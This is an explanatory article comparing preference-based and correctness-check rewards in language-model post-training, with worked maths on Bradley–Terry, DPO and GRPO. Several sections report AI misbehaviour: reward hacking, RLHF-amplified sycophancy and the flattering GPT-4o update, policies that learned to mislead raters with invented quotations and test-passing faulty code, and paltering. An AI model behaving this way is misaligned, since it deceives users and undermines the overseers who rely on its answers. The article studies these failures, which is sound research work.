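# Preference comparisons and correctness checks in training AI: what each does when a right answer exists and when it does not

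## Two kinds of question and two ways to reward an answer

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it to answer questions in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from. The two main sources are judgements of which of two answers is better and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

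Two prompts show why they need both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a model trained to reason, prints a competition problem: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The only solution is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Setting a = 3 gives x = 1, which anyone can check by putting both values into the equation. Here the better answer is the correct one, even if its algebra is clumsier.

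The other prompt comes from *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, in which Lambert asked two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets. The other wrote looser lines and included the old joke about a three-second memory. Two readers can firmly disagree about which poem is better without either being mistaken.

### Three kinds of task

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into three categories, rather than just those with a right answer and those without, because a question can have a right answer that cannot be recognised automatically.

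A task is checkable if a program can test its answers using a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes its working and puts the final number in a box. A few lines of code then find the box and compare its contents with 77. A checkable task can have more than one correct answer. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, which a program can test by running it on 0, 1 and 10 and checking for 0, 1 and 55. Many different functions pass and earn the same reward, even though some are far slower than others.

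A hard-to-verify task also has a right answer, but a simple automatic rule often fails to recognise it. Even the competition problem above has some of this difficulty. A student who writes √(a − ¾) − ½ has given an answer equal to the official one, though the two share almost no characters. Algebra software can handle that case, but it does less well with the answers Aggarwal and colleagues study, such as matrices, piecewise functions, or a sum over the elements of a finite group.

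An open-ended task, like the goldfish poem, has no reference answer at all, and quality depends on people's judgement.

Whether an answer can be easily checked depends partly on how the question is asked. A graduate-level algebra problem with ten answer options is easy to check, because the checker only has to compare letters. Without the options, the answer is hard to verify. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering problems, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.10 to 62.90, and that of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.33 to 55.58. Some drop was inevitable, because producing an expression is harder than picking one. But in one example they examined closely, the model had been reasoning backwards from the options, and without them it made false assumptions. Rewriting a task to suit a checker can therefore change the skill that the task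 exercises.

Many real requests also mix the two kinds of question. Someone might ask, for example, whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets. How the two drugs interact is a matter of fact, and a wrong statement could do harm. No reference book settles how bluntly to state the risk or how much reassurance to offer with it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, sorted the prompts that customers had sent to the company's models. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. Open-ended writing can still contain false statements, and the paper's labellers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately recorded whether it contained made-up information.

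### Training on comparisons

InstructGPT remains the standard example of preference training. Contractors first wrote their own answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference comparison, which is a label marking the better of two answers to the same prompt.

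A comparison covers only the two answers in it, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for any answer the policy might write. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

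The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better.

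Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

The scores come from a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which raters preferred A, the loss, which training reduces, is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the reward model already scores A higher by 2, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If it scores B higher by 2, the loss is about 2.13 and training strongly raises A's score relative to B's.

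The last step is the reinforcement learning. The policy receives prompts that need no human labels, writes an answer to each, and gets the reward model's score. A general-purpose algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without some restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This loop is preference RL. When people supply the comparisons, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model acting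 as judge can also supply them.

Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the separate reward model can go. Their argument starts from a known fact about the objective above: its best possible policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn this around and the score becomes β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both answers share the prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in the policy's own probabilities, with π for the policy, π₀ for its starting point, A for the preferred answer and B for the rejected one:

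DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

At the start of training π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2 for every pair. Training raises the probability of A relative to B and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied scores currently rank in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no sampling during training, which reduced computation enough for it to become a standard tool in open research. However, the policy learns only from a fixed set of pairs written in advance and gets no feedback on the new answers it would write as it changes.

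Neither version contains a term for truth, so correctness raises the score only if raters reliably prefer correct answers, just as any other quality they like would. If they prefer a fluent mistake, the mistake scores higher.

### Training on checks

Moving from preference RL to correctness checks takes a fairly small change. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the objective of preference RL, including the penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. It used roughly 30,000 prompts with checkers attached. Some were school-level and harder maths problems with known answers, and others were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as replying entirely in lower case. The paper named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR); verifier-based RL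 is a plainer name for the same method.

In the form of verifier-based RL that DeepSeek made popular, each round starts with the policy writing a group of answers to the same question. The verifier marks each one. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than its group, then raises the probability of the answers that did better and lowers that of the rest. A cap limits how much any single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and the penalty for drift applies as before. Training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's experiment in pure verifier-based RL, ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

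The algorithm is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, and it first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average as the expectation. For answer i with reward r(i), the advantage is

A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These values depend on how many of the answers are correct. The advantages sum to zero, so the update only shifts probability from the wrong answers towards the right ones.

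| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success produces a strong push, and a rare failure produces one in the opposite direction. The size of the reward makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Lambert and colleagues gave 10 for a correct answer, and DeepSeek's accuracy check could just as well give 1.

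In the top and bottom rows, where all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are then 0. The drift penalty still acts, but the policy learns nothing from the question. In verifier-based RL, the policy therefore learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a weakness on hard problems, where most answers in a group earn 0. For example, a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

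Every token in a correct answer receives the same advantage, +1.73, including the tokens of a faulty step that did not affect the result.

GRPO does not require a verifier, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model. The algorithm and the reward are separate choices, which matters when comparing results because papers often change both at once. The source of the reward still affects how GRPO behaves. A reward model almost never gives eight answers exactly the same score, so GRPO will train the model toward the higher-scoring answers and away from the lower-scoring ones, even if all eight are wrong.

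### How the two came to share a pipeline

Preference learning began as a way to train systems for goals that Christiano and colleagues called "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". Their example was a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, but a person can watch two attempts and say which looks better. The raters in their study compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Most of these early experiments, however, used video games and simulated movement tasks that a program could already score. The researchers hid the score from the learner and used it afterwards to measure how well the comparisons had replaced it.

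Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests in ordinary language. Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method, and Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the other large developers followed.

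Rewarding correct answers was an old idea in reinforcement learning, and several groups had tried it on language models from 2022 onwards. *Tülu 3* made it one stage of a general recipe, after imitation and DPO. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 used the method at a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began from a model that had only learned to predict text, and its reward depended only on the final answer and the layout. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

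However, the model was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-domain questions, which its checkers had never covered. For the finished R1, DeepSeek brought preferences back in the last stage of training, using a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Instead of using human rankings, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair four times, with the order of the two answers assigned at random.

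Pipelines in 2026 generally use both signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that sends tasks with verifiable answers to checkers and the rest to a model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. Lambert describes a newer arrangement, used for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 among others, in which developers train about ten specialist models, many by reinforcement learning, and then teach one final model to reproduce their behaviour.

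Developers also use comparisons where a right answer exists and checks where none does. For example, raters compare solutions to maths problems, and judges mark poems against written lists of criteria. Whether this is wise depends first on how often the reward goes to the wrong answer, and on which kinds of question. These mistakes do more damage when the model being trained can find and repeat them, gaining reward without doing what the designers meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and comparisons and checkers may not be equally vulnerable to it. Because much of what people ask has no simple checker, the choice also depends on whether a model that gets better at algebra gets better at anything else.

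## What raters' comparisons measure with and without a right answer

A preference comparison takes the same form whatever the question. If one rater compares two replies about a drug dose and another compares two poems, the reward model learns from both comparisons in the same way, but only the first rater can plainly be wrong. Counting bad labels therefore requires first knowing what the developers wanted from their raters.

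### Three jobs for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three things developers might want from raters' comparisons. Under extension, the raters stand in for the designers, who know roughly how they want the model to answer but don't have time to judge every pair. A good rater guesses what the designers would have said, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike. Under evidence, the raters supply information that the designers lack, so ignoring them would be irrational. Under authority, the raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give developers a reason to act whether or not anyone can show that the decisions are correct.

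Evidence can concern a plain fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or the views of a community, such as whether listeners would find a lyric offensive. A pharmacist can settle the question about the dose. The question about the lyric calls for something closer to an opinion poll. Each role has consequences for how a developer should run the project:

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | How to check their labels | How to add up their votes |
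|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers do | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or with each other | One verdict per pair, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement with each other | One verdict per pair |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the percentages |
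| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | A question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Published projects have made different choices. InstructGPT is an example of extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were training it towards their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic, also in 2022, let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this project as evidence because the researchers hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Jury learning comes closer to authority, since it lets the developer choose which groups of raters should decide, and in what proportions.

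The raters' role matters most when developers check the labels. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If there is a single target, whether a fact or the designers' opinion, low agreement means that some raters are missing it. If the raters are there to represent people who differ, low agreement is expected, and dropping the dissenters to raise kappa discards the information the raters were there to provide.

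Even on factual questions, such as the right dose of a drug, disagreement between two raters shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a misconception.

Many projects never tell raters which job they have. Contractors for InstructGPT were instructed to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they could reasonably wonder whether to judge this by company policy, common opinion or their own views. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why agreement is often low, but he offers no experiment to test this. He proposes labelling each quality of an answer separately. For the question about taking a painkiller with blood-pressure tablets, people with medical knowledge would judge the claims about the interaction, while the designers would decide how warm the reply should sound. This costs more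 than a single overall label, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

### Votes about facts and votes about taste

Adding up votes about a fact has a justification that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose five raters judge which of two answers gives the correct dose. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

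10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

So a majority of five mediocre raters is about as accurate as one good rater. A majority of eleven would be right about 92% of the time, and by Condorcet's jury theorem the figure approaches 100% as more raters are added. The theorem also implies the reverse when raters are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and every extra pair of raters lowers that figure.

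If 60% of readers prefer the rhyming goldfish poem and 40% prefer the looser one, a majority of five readers picked at random will prefer the rhyming poem about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The arithmetic is the same, but here the extra votes only make it more certain which group is larger. The 40% aren't mistaken, yet with 101 voters their preference loses almost every time. If taste differs between social groups, the same people may keep losing. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority votes under-represented some social groups.

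Training can then turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The best policy multiplies starting probabilities by e^(r/β), so if β is 0.1, two poems that start out equally likely end up at odds of e^(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The policy then writes the rhyming poem 98% of the time, even when the data include every individual vote. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority verdict, the reward model is trained on data that record only a win for the rhyming poem, with no evidence that anyone disagreed.

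Voting theorists have long distinguished these two cases. Peyton Young, in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), treated votes as noisy evidence of a correct ranking and asked which ranking they make most probable. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), contrasted that view with the more familiar one, in which voters want different things and the rule has to produce a compromise. They asked which common voting rules give the best estimate of the truth under some pattern of error. Only some do if voters err independently, but every voting rule does if their errors can be correlated in arbitrary ways.

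### How much disagreement is error

Real datasets mix both kinds of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. To find out which kind is more common in a dataset, a developer has to read the pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement among raters in two large collections. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about the winner, unless no rater had more than a slight preference. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

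The researchers then sorted samples of contested pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting appeared in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous request, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others, appeared in 14% and 24%. Matters such as style or an unclear request played a part in more than three quarters of the disagreements.

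So most of this disagreement was not error, but the figure has limits. Both collections consist mainly of open-ended requests from real users, and a set of maths problems would presumably give a different result. The researchers also had to use judgement in the sorting, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). More importantly, a study of disagreement can find only the mistakes that at least one rater caught. If all four raters miss an invented statistic, the pair is recorded as agreed.

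Reward models distinguish little between pairs on which raters agree and pairs on which they disagree. In principle, training on every individual vote should produce small score gaps for contested pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the gaps were about as large as for pairs on which raters agreed. Skywork, a strong public reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed and 76% where most raters had called a tie.

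A third possibility, besides error and taste, is that the rater had no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score a model's replies from 0 to 100, one rater saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The user had said "Hello" and the model had offered to help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical material at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot, which a different mood or context could change.

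Random answers weaken a vote without pushing it in any direction. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 78% of the time. Adding two who flip coins lowers that to 72%, barely above the 70% of a single careful rater. But the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured was partly systematic. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower out of 100. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Whether this filtering would produce a better reward model is still unknown, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Most of their evidence also comes from scores, and people may be more consistent when they compare answers side by side.

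### Mistakes that raters share

The jury theorem assumes that raters are right more often than not and err independently. Both assumptions can fail on factual questions because whatever makes a wrong answer convincing to one rater tends to make it convincing to others.

Suppose the raters in the earlier example are instead right 80% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, because its wrong answer is so plausible. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is now right 79% of the time instead of 84%. More seriously, hiring more raters barely helps. The figure never reaches 81% and settles at about 80%, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the questions where it is so plausible, even though agreement between raters would look excellent on them.

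Reward models that learn from raters' choices pick up the raters' preferences about style, among other things. *RM-Bench* is a test of reward models built to separate style from substance. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of the test's roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three versions of a good answer and three of a bad one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. In the hard comparisons, the good answer has the plainer style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance on these comparisons. Some of the prompts concern chat or safety, so not every failure is a factual error, but others concern maths and code, where a longer explanation does not make a wrong result right. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses the hard comparisons to test methods for removing style bias. JudgeBench, a related test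 for language models acting as judges, measures only whether the judge ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

Raters can follow citations to check an answer's facts. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web, and estimated how much each kind of citation helped an answer win. Citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had 0.27, and ones that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. These voters seem to have valued citations mostly for their appearance, and a policy trained on their choices would gain almost as much from adding irrelevant citations as from finding supporting ones.

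### Agreeing with the user

Another shared weakness is a preference for answers that agree with whoever asked the question, which leads to behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes it worse.

When a prompt contains a false belief, the policy's possible answers either go along with the belief or correct it. If the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones, even light training increases agreement. The size of the increase is proportional to the gap between the two averages multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy already agrees with the user. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so for the same gap, a policy that agrees 1% of the time shifts about 25 times less than one that agrees half the time. Heavier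 training is less predictable, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even when the correcting answers have the higher average.

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters, but it doesn't depend only on which kind of answer wins more often. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, the gap depends on the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer 60/40 in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the flattery is so blatant that 99% of them choose the correction. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won most of the comparisons.

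Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score sycophantic answers above correct ones. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint, such as a user saying they think the answer is X but are not sure. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more samples made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Optimising for raters' preferences can therefore also reduce sycophancy, wherever the raters' choices have trained the reward model to favour the truth.

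OpenAI met this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. By the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company sided with the small group of users who had tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

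We can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the episode, because several changes went in at once. The ratings were also for single answers rather than comparisons, and they came from the users whose beliefs were at stake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that getting ratings from these users is the worst arrangement. A user who holds a misconception will tend to like an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater might know better.

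### Training against people who cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on whether preference training exploits people's blind spots. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, based on the small open model Llama 2 7B, had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The researchers ran the task twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments for this task and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. There were too few human judgements of programs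 to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated one by rewarding the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

People then judged the policies' answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

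| Task and training reward | Change in approval | How often raters were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. One such program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier.

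An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin flip. If those raters erred independently, the jury theorem implies that pooling their votes would lower accuracy. A majority of five would be right only about 34% of the time, compared with 41.5% for a single rater.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, which the policy received only for choosing the correct option or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted grew far less than in the original training. This suggests that the policies had learned to persuade because of the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself.

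Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code, which showed how imperfect those rewards were. During training on the reading task, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. Because the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward only the persuasiveness of the argument. In their own reruns of the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

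They repeated the run that used the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and prompted the policy to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as it had in their reproduction of the original, so something besides the missing passages also mattered. They did not test whether it was the model or the prompting.

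The claim that ordinary preference training produced the effect therefore no longer holds, at least for the reading task. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because people judging long documents often cannot read them in full either. That fairly describes much rating work, but their paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. The replication also has gaps, since it covered only one of the three runs and did not repeat the study with people.

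Part of the original finding survives. The people in the study had the passage in front of them and still accepted many more wrong answers after training. So a policy trained on a reward that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones can learn persuasive habits that mislead real readers, including readers who could have checked. The experiment no longer shows how often production training resembles that situation. Nobody has rerun the programming experiment either. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of its problem statements were cut short, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Its reward also came from a weak checker rather than a model of anyone's preferences, so the result is as much evidence against poor tests as against comparisons.

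*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar result with a different measure. Preference training raised the share of answers that received a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). None of these requires a false answer, so a reader who checks facts one by one might miss them all.

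### Better-informed raters

A defender of preference training can reply that these are mostly failures of hurried or uninformed people, and that labels should improve if raters have expertise, more time, tools and something to check against. Reasonable evidence supports this, and the strongest comes from the failed replication. Chandna and colleagues used a general reward model based on people's preferences and not trained on the reading task. The policy learned to answer correctly when the reward model had the passage to check against, but learned almost nothing when it didn't.

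Expertise seems to help as well. *SciArena* (2025) collects votes from researchers on questions about the scientific literature. Unlike the general public in *Search Arena*, its voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text beside them. Length also swayed them less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena* and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. The questions and systems also differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found similar preferences in a second set of research questions. Raters preferred fewer but more varied citations and marked answers down if the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Length still had an estimated effect of 21.4% on the win rate.

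More time helps only if raters spend it looking for mistakes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers they were comparing and found that they were more likely to reread the answer they chose than the one they rejected. They may have been confirming their choice rather than testing it. The researchers suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer, so that raters read to the end.

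Selecting better raters is hard. Wen and colleagues trained their raters, dismissed the careless ones and paid for accuracy, but training the model still raised the raters' error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their raters' consistency, so recruiters could not have used those traits to screen for it. Developers also have to listen to experts. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its launch, but they had no measurements to weigh against the favourable numbers from users.

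Raters get the most reliable help from a reference answer. Lambert notes that in mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one, and that in such narrow areas these pairs can work better than ones based on judgements of quality. Each pair then records the result of a correctness check, so it is only as good as that check. No such check exists for the goldfish poem. Raters with more time may give a more considered opinion of it, and raters who are poets will give a different one, but neither group can find out which poem is correct.

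## What is kept and lost when answers are compared instead of scored

Even if raters knew the right answer, read to the end and always chose as the developer would want, their comparisons would record only which of two answers is better, not whether either is good or how far apart they are. On maths problems, this missing information is enough for a flawless set of labels to favour the less accurate of two methods.

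### Pairs with no difference in correctness

A developer usually builds a comparison by sampling two answers to the same prompt from the policy. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that exactly one is right is 2p(1 − p).

| Chance that an answer is right | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
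| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

At most half of the pairs contain information about correctness, and very few do when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The share across a set of problems can be lower than the policy's average accuracy suggests. For example, a policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has an accuracy of 50% but produces no pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

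Verifier-based RL has a similar limit, but its groups are larger. When p is 10%, a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers 57% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups.

When raters must choose between two correct answers, one still wins, and DPO initially gives that pair as much weight as a pair in which one answer is wrong. The policy learns whatever separated the two answers, such as length or layout. From two wrong answers, it learns which kind of mistake raters prefer. This can still be useful, because raters might favour an attempt that went wrong only in its last line, while a pass/fail checker would give it no credit. Developers who have a checker can avoid such pairs by matching right answers with wrong ones.

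None of this matters for the goldfish poem. Neither poem is correct, so every pair can show something about what readers like.

### How the better method loses eight to two

Suppose a policy can either answer maths problems directly or work more slowly and check its own steps. On ten problems, the direct method solves seven, and the self-checking method solves the same seven and two more. Raters always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and when both answers are correct or both are wrong, they prefer the shorter one.

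| Number of problems | Direct method | Self-checking method | Raters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | Right | Direct, because it is shorter |
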